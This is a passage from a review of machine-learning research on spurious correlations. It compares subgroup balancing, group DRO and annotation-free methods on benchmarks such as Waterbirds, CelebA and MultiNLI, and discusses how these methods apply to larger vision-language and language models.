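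*Let Samples Speak* (2025) does this by clustering the training examples and sampling equally from the apparent majority and minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. These scores are close to or above those of SUBG in the 2021 comparison, though the experiments differ too much for a ranking. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for shortcuts and describes each one as a logical expression. It then uses these expressions to divide the training data into groups for balancing, so nobody has to annotate the examples.

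Both papers test their methods on datasets with known spurious attributes, which are needed to measure worst-group accuracy. A high score shows that a method recovered groups similar to those researchers had already named, but not how often the method would find a shortcut that nobody suspected, or whether the classifier has switched to one.

### Tests on larger models

For a large model that classifies from a prompt alone, there is no training set to balance. On Waterbirds, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) prompts Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model, to ignore the background. Writing that instruction also requires someone to know that the background is the problem.

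Balancing becomes relevant again when people adapt such a model to a task. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adapts CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The method first uses CLIP to infer the attribute of each image from text descriptions, then gives more weight during training to the groups that the model misclassifies. The weights depend on errors instead of group size, so the method is closer to group DRO than to SUBG.

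Model size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on an instruction-following task. With one of their training methods, direct preference optimization, raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 1.6, 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively. The largest model was still the most accurate at both levels. These are single results on one task, and the models generated text rather than choosing a class.

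New methods often use the old models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses ResNet-50 and BERT to follow earlier work. *UNMASK* uses BERT and the similar RoBERTa because an earlier study had established which shortcuts each of them learns. Testing on models with known shortcuts is a sensible way to check a discovery method, but the results don't cover models a thousand times larger.

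None of these experiments compares SUBG, RWG and group DRO on the same large model, so they don't show whether balancing is still competitive with group DRO at that scale. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* gives a theorem for one case in which balancing wouldn't matter. Suppose that within each class, the features of a frozen pretrained model have nearly the same distribution for both values of an attribute, with a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The accuracy of any last layer then differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two groups in a class, however unbalanced its training data were. But a model that can describe the background of a picture must represent it somewhere in its features, so $\varepsilon$ is probably large for such a model. The theorem then guarantees very little, and the balance of the fine-tuning data could still matter.
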